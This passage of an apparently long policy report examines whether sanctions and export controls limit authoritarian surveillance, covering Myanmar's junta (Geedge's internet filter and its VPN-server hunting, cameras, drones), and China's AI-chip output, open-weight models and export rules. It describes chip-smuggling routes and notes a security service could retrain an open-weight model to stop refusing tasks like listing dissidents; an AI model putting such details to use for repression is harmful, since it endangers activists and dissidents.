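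Iran's security forces came close enough to dissolving to show how uncertain their obedience is. Saberi exchanged handwritten messages with an officer in the Special Units, the riot police, which had at least 60,000 deployable members in 2013. The day before the January blackout, the officer wrote that all the officers at his station believed the regime was collapsing. His family wanted him to quit, and he was strongly against shooting protesters, but he said, "If I disobey, they'll kill me." He is one man, a Kurd in a force whose commanders distrusted Kurds, and he may not be typical, but his reasoning would hold for many others. Each officer obeys because he expects the rest to obey, and if enough of them stopped expecting it, the force could dissolve very quickly.

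Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove this weakness. Neither Iran nor North Korea has tested the idea, since people still do the informing, arresting and shooting in both countries. Their experience shows that a regime with loyal enforcers needs little compute, so the third of the five conditions fails for such a regime. It provides little evidence about a ruler who lacks those enforcers.

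Some of North Korea's cameras monitor the guards. A former soldier at a road checkpoint told Williams and Slavney that soldiers there checked identity cards in front of the camera, then led people to a blind spot to take bribes. A few thousand cameras covering checkpoints, barracks and police stations without blind spots would let a small loyal group keep a much larger force obedient. That would take far less hardware than watching the whole population, and probably less than Iran already has.

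A new junta would inherit an army and a police force but not an informer network like North Korea's, which took decades to organise. Language models could do some of the informers' work by transcribing calls and reading messages, which would require accelerators, though perhaps not many. Replacing riot police with robots would be much harder. Replacing Iran's Special Units alone, one for one, would take about 60,000 robots capable of crowd control, and they would probably have to come from China.

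## Myanmar's junta after the 2021 coup

Myanmar is the closest recent case to a new regime that foreign governments try to cut off before it is secure. The generals overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021, and Western governments restricted their supplies within weeks. Unlike Iran and North Korea, which built their systems of control over decades, the generals had to build theirs under sanctions. Almost six years after the coup, they still don't control large parts of the country.

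### What foreign hostility does to coup leaders

Foreign governments react very differently to different coups. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, its West African neighbours closed their borders within days and Nigeria cut off its electricity supply, but they lifted most of these sanctions seven months later. The United States avoided calling the Egyptian army's takeover in 2013 a coup and withheld part of its military aid only temporarily. Delay makes a coup harder to reverse, because doing so often requires "quick and decisive action", according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

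Hostile reactions seem to shorten coup leaders' time in power. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) compared how long coup leaders lasted with how domestic and foreign actors responded to their coups. International responses had a large effect on tenure, especially those from strong actors. Weaker evidence suggested that other states mattered most during the Cold War and international organisations mattered most after it.

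Soest and Wahman (2014), in *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, looked at all US, EU and UN sanctions on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010, whether or not a coup had caused them. They found that rulers were more likely to lose power under sanctions that explicitly aimed at more democracy, but found no such link for sanctions in general. An earlier study by Nikolay Marinov of 136 countries from 1947 to 1999 found that sanctions in general were associated with an increase of about 28% in a leader's yearly risk of losing power.

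That effect is modest. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance of losing power each year. Sanctions would raise that chance to 12.8% and lower the ruler's chance of lasting five years from 59% to 50%.

Governments may also choose to sanction rulers who already look weak. A ruler's exit needn't end the regime, since another general can take over. Foreign hostility may also make the rulers who stay in power harsher. Thyne and Hitch argue in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* that coup leaders tend towards authoritarianism when foreigners condemn them, because they then rely on repression to survive.

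These studies measure foreign pressure as a whole, so they can't show whether a shortage of equipment had any effect. In the main mechanism that Soest and Wahman describe, sanctions leave a ruler with less money to hand out to elite supporters, who start to defect. In Guatemala in 1993, President Jorge Serrano dissolved parliament, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions, and the army then removed him.

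Powell, who co-wrote the 2018 study, and a colleague have argued that countries are more likely to return to civilian rule after a coup if they depend heavily on foreign trade. Myanmar trades mostly with China and Thailand, neither of which joined the sanctions.

### Western sanctions and their easing

Three days after the coup, the new rulers tried to withdraw about $1 billion that Myanmar's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but American officials blocked the transfer. On 18 February the Commerce Department adopted a presumption of denial for licence applications involving the defence and home affairs ministries, the armed forces and the security services (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021).

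| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | US sanctions on the coup leaders; first export restrictions |
| March 2021 | Myanmar moves to a stricter US export group; four organisations join the Entity List |
| March and April 2021 | US, UK and EU sanctions on the army's two business conglomerates |
| April 2021 | US controls on supplies to military intelligence |
| February 2022 | EU sanctions on the state oil and gas company |
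| June 2023 | US sanctions on two state banks |
| August 2023 | US threat of sanctions on anyone who supplies jet fuel |
| July 2025 | US lifts sanctions on several businessmen and companies close to the junta |
| October 2026 | US lifts sanctions on a relative of a conglomerate's chair |
| November 2026 | UK sanctions on five officers; plan to ban jet fuel exports |

The March rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Burma* (2021), made it harder to export and re-export sensitive goods to Myanmar. It added Myanmar to China, Russia and Venezuela on the list of countries under American military end-use restrictions, which require a licence for certain goods if a military buyer will use them. The rule also placed new limits on microprocessors and on some foreign-made products of American technology, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS implements new Burma export controls* (2021).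 But it partly restored a licence exception for computers that the United States had suspended in February. In April the bureau added licence requirements for Myanmar's military intelligence, which it identified as the Office of Chief of Military Security Affairs (Crowell & Moring's *BIS issues interim final rule with corrections* (2021)).

The measures imposed on Myanmar after the coup were much narrower than those imposed on Russia a year later. A civilian ministry could still import Chinese cameras and Chinese-assembled servers, often legally. However, the later US licence requirements for advanced AI chips did cover Myanmar, because it had been under a US arms embargo since the 1990s and was already in Country Group D:5.

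The basic export restrictions are still in place, according to the US Commerce Department's *Burma Country Commercial Guide*, but governments have not kept up the pressure. In July 2025 the US Treasury removed several of the junta's business allies, including an arms maker, from its sanctions list. It removed another name in October 2026, according to Frontier Myanmar's *US lifts sanctions* (2026). The same month, Burma Campaign UK complained in *Two Years Since New UK Sanctions Against Burmese Military* (2026) that Britain had stopped looking for the army's sources of money and arms and had not explained why.

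Britain changed course only after the International Court of Justice ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Four days later the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, announced sanctions on five officers and said the government was preparing a law against supplying aviation fuel (DVB's *UK formally recognizes Rohingya genocide, sanctions 5 Myanmar generals* (2026)). One of the five had commanded the region where an airstrike on a hospital killed 33 civilians. Any British fuel ban would come nearly six years after the coup at the earliest.

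### Phones and Telenor's exit

The army inherited some means of intercepting communications. The state operator, Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT), had worked with the Israeli company Cognyte in 2020 on equipment for tapping calls in real time, according to *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by Justice For Myanmar, an activist group that opposes the junta. A Chinese state-owned company later supplied a system for locating phones. The army also part-owned another national operator, Mytel, with a company belonging to Vietnam's defence ministry.

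Telenor Myanmar was harder for the junta to control because it belonged to a Norwegian company. Telenor announced in mid-2021 that it was selling the business, and later said the junta wanted it to switch on interception equipment, which would have broken European sanctions. The sale went through in 2022. The operator, now called ATOM, belongs to a joint venture between a Lebanese group and Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with ties to the army.

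Sanctions on surveillance equipment thus helped to drive out an operator that was reluctant to use it, and the network passed to a group with military ties. A better outcome would have required a buyer the junta couldn't pressure, but the junta could pressure anyone who owned phone masts in Myanmar. Telenor itself had complied with many orders before it left. Citing leaked documents, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in August 2025 that the company had handed over the traffic data of 1,300 customers or blocked their phones. About 500 of them were at immediate risk of arrest. Justice For Myanmar links Telenor's data to the arrest of two well-known democracy activists, Kyaw Min Yu (known as Jimmy) and Phyo Zeya Thaw, whom the junta executed in 2022.

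### Geedge Networks' filter

The junta's most advanced purchase came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. More than 100,000 internal company documents, leaked in 2025, show that Geedge sold similar technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

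The core product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is a set of boxes in internet providers' data centres. A device on the optical fibre copies the traffic and keeps the line working if the other equipment fails. The boxes identify which app or website each connection belongs to, and apply rules that block it, slow it down or let it pass. Other servers store records of the connections. The system can't read much of the traffic, because it is encrypted, but it can log who connected to what and locate a phone by the mast it is using. *Myanmar*, an index of the leaked files by Lantern, which makes an anti-censorship tool, describes records that list a subscriber's phone number and device number next to each connection.

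Geedge ran a pilot in Myanmar between June and November 2022. Six operators took part that year, and by 2024, 13 operators had the system in 26 data centres. Officials set the rules from two centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw. The leaked files name Frontiir, an internet provider with British, Norwegian and Danish state investors, as one of the 13. Frontiir denies having the equipment, and Justice For Myanmar considers the denial false. ATOM's owner would neither confirm nor deny that such systems exist.

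All this took little hardware. Lantern counts at least 25 of the filtering boxes at Mytel's site in Yangon. If each of the 26 data centres had as many, the country would have 650. The real number is probably lower because Mytel is one of the largest operators. Ordinary server processors can handle most of the processing. Geedge assembled the equipment in China, and a few trucks could have carried it across the border.

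Keeping the filter useful takes more effort than installing it. People get around it with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their traffic inside an encrypted connection to a server abroad. VPN companies keep changing their servers, so Geedge ran a laboratory operation for Myanmar. Its engineers took apart VPN apps, used automated test connections to find their servers, and sent the addresses to Myanmar as updates, often weekly. For one app, they made 17,554 test connections and found 4,073 servers. For Lantern's VPN, they collected at least 400 new addresses a week in the summer of 2024.

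Geedge's customer would quickly notice if this work stopped, because a list of VPN servers starts going out of date within days, whereas a face recognition network installed in 2022 still recognises the same faces. The contract reflected this dependence, with Geedge offering a three-year warranty that included monthly updates, visiting technicians and express delivery of spare parts. After that, the ministry was expected to buy a support package with two resident engineers. When Mytel's technicians tried to fix a fault themselves in April 2024, they botched the repair and the national cybersecurity centre had to step in.

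A cut-off could badly hurt this system, but only China could impose it. Western companies have far less influence. Geedge protected its software with Sentinel HASP, a Western product that checks whether a customer has a valid licence, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The maker could stop selling it to Geedge, but licences already issued would probably keep working, and Geedge could write its own replacement. In Pakistan, Geedge took over the national filter after the Canadian company Sandvine left in 2023, and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's machines (Lantern, 2025).

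The filter seems to have worked, though not completely. Measurements by OONI, a project that tracks internet censorship, showed that access to the anti-censorship tool Psiphon was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. But Geedge's engineers noted that some traffic from another service, Panda VPN, still got through. The junta evidently didn't trust filtering alone, since it also ordered 74 internet shutdowns in 2024.

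The research group Data for Myanmar counted nearly 1,500 arrests over posts on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram between 2022 and 2024. It is hard to say how many of these the filter caused, because police can read public posts without special equipment and also search phones by hand at checkpoints.

### Cameras and checkpoints

The army took over camera projects that the elected government had begun. In December 2020 the authorities in Naypyidaw switched on 335 cameras from the Chinese company Huawei as part of a "Safe City" scheme, with software that could recognise faces and number plates and compare them with a wanted list. Huawei told Human Rights Watch that the recognition software came from other companies. Reuters reported in July 2022 that the junta had started camera projects in at least five more cities, including Mawlamyine and Taunggyi, and that local firms were supplying equipment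 from Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision.

Myanmar's network was tiny next to Moscow's, which had 213,000 cameras that year. No good public count shows how far it has grown. Its small scale probably owes more to limited money and electricity and to competing priorities than to sanctions, since cameras were cheap and Chinese companies were willing to sell them.

The junta may get more use from a database than from its cameras. It checks travellers against lists of wanted people using what it calls the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System. Officials at checkpoints and transport hubs enter an identity number, and hotels' guest registrations reportedly feed into the system too. It can flag activists, striking civil servants and men avoiding conscription. One kilobyte of text on each of Myanmar's roughly 55 million people would take up about 55 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The main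 expenses are the soldiers at the checkpoints and the officials who keep the lists accurate.

### Drones and the choice of suppliers

Before the coup, the army had Chinese CH-3A drones and had ordered Russian Orlan-10E reconnaissance drones. Resistance groups were quicker to use small drones. From 2021 they bought commercial quadcopters and farm drones, mostly Chinese, and fitted them to drop home-made bombs. From about 2024 the army did the same on a larger scale and added jammers, which block the signals that control an opponent's drones. It also began bombing from motorised paragliders, which need little fuel and no foreign technicians. One such attack killed about two dozen people at a festival gathering in central Myanmar in October 2025.

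The clearest sign that restrictions can reduce supply is the fall in the junta's purchases of weapons and related goods. Tom Andrews, the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, found that purchases made through the international banking system fell from $377 million in the year to March 2023 to $253 million in the following year. Purchases from Singapore fell from more than $110 million to just over $10 million after its government investigated companies that Andrews had named, while purchases from Thailand rose from about $60 million to almost $130 million.

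Thailand made up for about 70% of the loss from Singapore. Together the two countries account for only about $30 million of the $124 million fall. Most of the remaining decline must have involved other suppliers, chiefly China, Russia and India, which had not sanctioned the junta. American sanctions on the state banks may have made it harder to pay them. The junta may also have run short of dollars, or paid in ways the figures don't capture.

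Russia sold the junta fighter jets but was short of equipment itself. In December 2022 a Russian tank manufacturer reportedly bought back sights and cameras it had sold to Myanmar's army. Chinese companies are the main arms suppliers, according to Justice For Myanmar, and they also maintain and overhaul the weapons. In October 2024 the junta set up a committee to plan a joint security company with China that would handle imports of weapons and communications equipment.

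### China's pressure on both sides

China has also used its position against the junta. On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies attacked the junta's forces near the Chinese border. Beijing was angry that the junta had failed to close online fraud centres there, many of which targeted Chinese citizens, and at first it did little to stop the offensive. The junta lost hundreds of military posts and several border crossings. In August 2024 one of the three groups, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), captured Lashio, a city with a regional military headquarters.

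Beijing apparently began to fear that the junta would collapse. It closed border crossings and cut off electricity, water and internet to areas the MNDAA controlled. Chinese officials also held the group's leader in China, though they said he was there for medical treatment. In April 2025 the MNDAA gave Lashio back to the junta while Chinese monitors watched. China also pressed the United Wa State Army, the strongest ethnic army, to stop supplying others. It warned the Kachin Independence Army that it might stop buying rare earth minerals from Kachin territory unless the group ended its attack on the town of Bhamo.

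Tighter Chinese controls on drones and their parts hurt the resistance more than the army. The army can sign contracts with state-owned suppliers, while resistance groups have to buy from shops and smugglers. Resistance members reported steep price rises and shortages in 2024 and 2025. Western sanctions could have the same effect if they stopped all drones, radios or satellite terminals from entering a country but left the regime with a friendly supplier.

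Lashio's return to the junta is the best example in Myanmar of a supply cut-off that changed who controlled territory. China could force the change because, unlike Western governments, it bordered Myanmar, controlled electricity and trade as well as equipment, and was ready to use all three within months.

### What slowed the junta

Armed resistance is the most obvious cause. A BBC study found in late 2024 that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory, while ethnic armies and other resistance groups held 42% and the rest was contested. The army's area included most of the big cities, so its share of the population was larger. The army has since retaken several towns. Surveillance in Yangon is of limited use against resistance forces in the hills, especially those that bypass the junta's internet filter by connecting through satellite.

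The army was also short of people. Ye Myo Hein, a Myanmar researcher, estimated in 2023 that it had about 150,000 personnel, fewer than the 300,000 or more that outsiders had long assumed. It had lost at least 21,000 to death, injury, desertion and defection since the coup. In February 2024 the junta activated a conscription law and planned to draft about 60,000 people a year. Many young people fled abroad or joined the resistance to avoid it, but conscription gave the army new troops for its later offensives.

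Hundreds of thousands of teachers, doctors, railway workers and other state employees also went on strike after the coup, and many never returned. Local officials resigned or fled after resistance groups began killing those who worked for the junta. These losses directly weakened surveillance, which needs people to register households, update wanted lists and follow up matches.

The junta has been short of money since it took power. The economy shrank by about 18% in the year to September 2021, and a dollar cost around 1,300 kyat before the coup but more than 4,000 on the open market by 2025. In October 2026 the parliament formed after the junta's election approved more borrowing from the central bank. Sanctions caused part of the shortage, as did strikes, war and the departure of foreign investors, but the junta still earns foreign currency from gas exports to Thailand and China.

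The timing suggests that a lack of surveillance hardware was not the army's main problem. The number of operators with Geedge's equipment rose from six to 13 between 2022 and 2024, while the army was suffering its worst defeats. The army's recovery in 2025 followed conscription, heavier use of drones and Chinese pressure on the ethnic armies. It began before the United States started removing names from its sanctions list in late July, although most of that year's gains came afterwards.

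Shortages of weapons and fuel may have mattered more. The fall in recorded purchases overlapped with the offensive of October 2023, and an army with more helicopters and spare parts might have held some of the posts it lost. But Amnesty International has repeatedly traced jet fuel reaching Myanmar through intermediaries, and the air force has carried out airstrikes throughout the war.

The share due to each cause can't be measured from the evidence, because the causes reinforced each other. Resistance used up soldiers and equipment, the war reduced tax revenue, and a poorer government could buy less even where no sanction stopped it. Monthly records of how many aircraft could fly, or records of orders that banks had blocked, would help distinguish a supply shortage from a lack of money. The answer is clearer for surveillance equipment, which China was willing to sell. The junta's filter went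 from a pilot to nationwide use within about two years.

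## China as chipmaker and as supplier to sanctioned states

China sold Myanmar's junta an internet filter, cameras and drones. It would find it much harder to supply a new regime with the best AI accelerators, because it doesn't have enough of them for its own companies. The United States also restricts China's access to chips, and China has responded with the largest attempt by any country to replace the leading chip supply chain.

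### What it takes to make an accelerator

Engineers first design the chip with specialised software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate this market. The US government stopped sales of such software to China in May 2025 and allowed them again in July. Chinese alternatives exist, mostly for less advanced chips.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines that use 193-nanometre light and print coarser patterns.

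The finished piece of silicon, called a die, needs very fast memory next to it, or its arithmetic units sit idle for lack of data. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024.

Finally, a packaging plant joins the dies and the memory on a base with thousands of tiny wires. A single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers get more computing power by putting several into one package. China is more self-sufficient in packaging than in the other stages. Huawei, its leading accelerator designer, expects most of its planned gains until 2028 to come from larger packages.

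### Working without the best lithography

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer dies, prints fine patterns with the coarse light by splitting each one into several coarser patterns and printing those in turn. This takes more machine time, and each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. The research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips reaches 224 million.

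Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* mentions a report that China has obtained a foreign one, but a single machine is more useful for study than for production.

The workaround also lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but at an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei probably accepted less silicon per chip in return for more working chips.

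SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Even so, SMIC's capacity may no longer limit the number of chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, more than twice what Huawei needed. Memory had become the scarce component, so controls on memory now limit how many accelerators China can make. Lithography controls now mainly affect the quality of those accelerators.

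### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 convert each chip into H100s by its TPP.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
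| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also make accelerators, so China's total is higher. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers probably get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

The gap is smaller for some of the work a security service would want. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often matters more than peak speed. The Ascend 950DT and the B300 offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

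Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 are older 910Cs with Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and another 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled memory. Together, these make up a third of the chips but about two-fifths of the computing power, because the 910C has a higher total processing performance than the 950. Many of the 910C's dies also came from TSMC. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

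Epoch AI expects the stock of foreign memory to run out in 2026. It estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, hardly more than now, while Nvidia would be approaching 100 million. The forecasts for Huawei could be too low if Chinese memory makers expand faster than expected or smuggling grows. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it couldn't meet demand.

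The comparison with Nvidia hardly matters for a smaller state. Huawei produces the equivalent of about 2,400 H100s a day, so in less than four days it matches the computing power of the roughly 8,000 H100s that probably reached Russia from India in 2024. China could equip a friendly security service with 1% of Huawei's annual production, if it chose to.

### Nearly level in open-weight models

China has stayed close to the leaders in AI models despite this shortage. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

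Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the main OpenAI and Google models at 53. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, about the previous model, said that Moonshot was competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

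These results don't show that a country can build leading models with domestic chips, and Chinese companies still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

They imported it before the controls tightened, smuggled it and rented it abroad. Mishel Kondi of C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, told Tom's Hardware that buyers use universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and shell companies in places such as the Cayman Islands. The American guidance of May 2026 against purchases by overseas subsidiaries let existing data centres keep operating, according to TBS News' *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. Only the November rule on remote access addressed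 renting directly.

It is hard to say how much each route contributes, but renting may be very important. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that serves Chinese customers, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, as much as Huawei expects to earn from all its AI chips in 2026. At the prices in the table, a dollar also buys about 3.4 times as much peak computing power from Nvidia as from Huawei. However, the Megaspeed deals were spread over several years, and some of the chips may have served other customers.

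A regime that downloads Kimi benefits from this hardware without buying it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that users can also adapt such models for new purposes. A security service could retrain one to stop refusing requests such as drawing up lists of dissidents. Eight Ascend 950DTs, each with 96 gigabytes of memory, could hold a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter and would cost about $160,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price.

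Open-weight models are therefore a good substitute for the services that American developers refuse to offer in sanctioned countries. A police force can summarise phone calls just as well with a model that is three months behind, although the lag would matter to a company competing with OpenAI.

### The American offer of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell some accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused applications to export them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau now considers each application individually if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This covers Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

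The sales are subject to strict conditions. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment. Sales to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and they must not delay American customers' orders. The buyer must prevent military and blacklisted users from accessing the chips, even remotely. A separate order put a 25% tariff on chips of this class that enter the United States for re-export.

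Washington announced a rule under which Nvidia could have sent up to 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million in the United States. Those 500,000 chips would have equalled more than half of Huawei's computing output for 2026. But Chinese customs officers were reportedly told a day after the announcement not to let the chips in, according to Tom's Hardware, presumably to protect demand for domestic ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero".

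The offer did not help other sanctioned states. Washington still refuses nearly all applications for Russia, Iran, Myanmar and the rest of Country Group D:5, and sellers must disclose any remote users in those countries.

### Accelerators for other countries

China's technology companies have ordered most of what Huawei can make. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, committed $5.6 billion to Huawei's 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory than the 950DT. Even at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, that would buy 280,000 chips, or 37% of the 750,000 Huawei plans to make in 2026. Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders. Bryanski (2026) points out in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* that Sberbank, whose talks in May were inconclusive, has to compete with all three.

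A government can overrule such a queue, though. The research firm TAdviser valued Russia's market for AI accelerators in 2025 at 62.7 billion roubles, roughly $750 million, or about 6% of Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips. Meeting all of that demand would inconvenience ByteDance only slightly. Scarcity therefore doesn't explain why Beijing hasn't told Chinese companies to sell to Russia, although it does explain why they are in no hurry to do so.

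Fear of American penalties is probably the more important reason. It kept SMIC and Hua Hong from making Russia's processors. Huawei has less to lose because it has been on the US Entity List since 2019, but it still sells phones and telecoms equipment in many countries and needs banks to collect payment. American prosecutors also charged it in 2019 with misleading banks about its business in Iran.

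In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US export controls, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls*, 2025). The bureau soon softened the wording. Such a warning can deter countries that also want American chips. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the project almost at once. A regime that already can't buy from Nvidia has little reason to heed such a warning.

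Secondary sanctions are also harder to impose on a supplier that the sanctioning states need. In 2026 the EU sanctioned Yangzhou Yangjie, a Chinese chipmaker, for its dealings with Russia. About a month later, in late May, the European Commission proposed a nine-month exemption because European carmakers had warned that their chip supplies could run out within weeks.

Few exports of Chinese accelerators are publicly known. VTB's Chinese GPUs in Russia are the clearest case in a sanctioned state. Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Russia also gets chip designs from China. Tramplin Electronics, a Russian company founded in 2025, is marketing Irtysh, a general-purpose processor based on a design from the Chinese company Loongson. Nvidia-based cards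 still made up about 84% of accelerators sold in Russia in 2025, and the most popular was the RTX 4060, a gaming card.

### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned exports would include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with dies placed side by side or stacked.

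China's commerce ministry said the controls do not cover goods made with the listed technologies. A Chinese company could therefore still sell a regime a finished accelerator or camera system, but might need permission to teach it how to make one, which suits a country that wants to sell these products without creating competitors.

The ministry said that installing a restricted AI model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but that providing access through an app or programming interface, or supplying a small version that runs on a phone or other device, would not. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. Companies that release restricted technology as open source would automatically get a licence.

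A regime that has already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore unaffected, but has no guarantee of getting the next model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Comments on the draft rules closed on 15 November. Until the final rules appear, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, which gives the government a better idea of who is buying them.

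### What China sells freely and what it lacks

| Goods | China's own supply | Main obstacle for a sanctioned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and video recorders | Plentiful | Money |
| Network equipment and internet filters | Plentiful | Money; continued updates |
| Small drones and their parts | Plentiful | Price; formal limits on military use |
| Open-weight models | Free to download | Hardware to run them |
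| Older and weaker accelerators | Moderate | Secondary sanctions |
| Leading accelerators and HBM | Short | Chinese demand; secondary sanctions |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | None in mass production | China can't supply them |

The first four rows cover most of what the Russian, Iranian and Burmese authorities have used for surveillance. The fourth of the five conditions, that no outside supplier fills the gap, clearly fails for these goods. It holds best for leading accelerators, which a regime would need to train large models of its own. Weaker accelerators are the difficult case, because they are good enough for surveillance and China makes enough to spare some. Whether a regime gets them depends on how much trouble with Washington the Chinese government will accept for that customer and how much leverage it wants over that regime.

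### The price of a single supplier

A regime that buys everything from China pays more, as Russia's factories have for machine tools, and gives Beijing a way to put pressure on it. China put such pressure on Myanmar's generals in 2023, when it let an offensive against them proceed, and on the ethnic armies a year later.

China has become more willing to use supplies this way. In October 2025 it announced case-by-case review of exports of certain rare earths intended for chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). It suspended the measures a month later in a truce with Washington. In June 2026 it added ten American organisations to its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones (Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding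 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). China's newer export rules can also cover goods made abroad with Chinese content, much as the American rules do, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations*. Beijing could therefore act against middlemen in Dubai or Bangkok if it wanted to cut off a regime's supplies completely.

China can also reward buyers. Its commerce ministry has promised to ease technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up.

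How quickly China could hurt a customer depends on the product. An internet filter like the one Geedge Networks sold to Myanmar becomes less useful within weeks without updates, but cameras and downloaded models would keep working for years. Some Chinese scholars see open models as a subtler source of influence. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt them will also accept Chinese technical standards and norms, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". The Russia Program similarly argues that the more Russian developers build on Qwen, the harder they find it to change models. But difficulty changing models is a much weaker threat than losing access to spare parts.

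Rulers know about this danger. Allen Maggard, also of C4ADS, thinks Moscow would prefer to be Beijing's partner in a technology bloc, but he expects the relationship to favour China. In a 2024 survey by the Russian firm K2 Cyber Security, 30% of companies said that replacing imports had in practice meant switching from Western to Chinese software.

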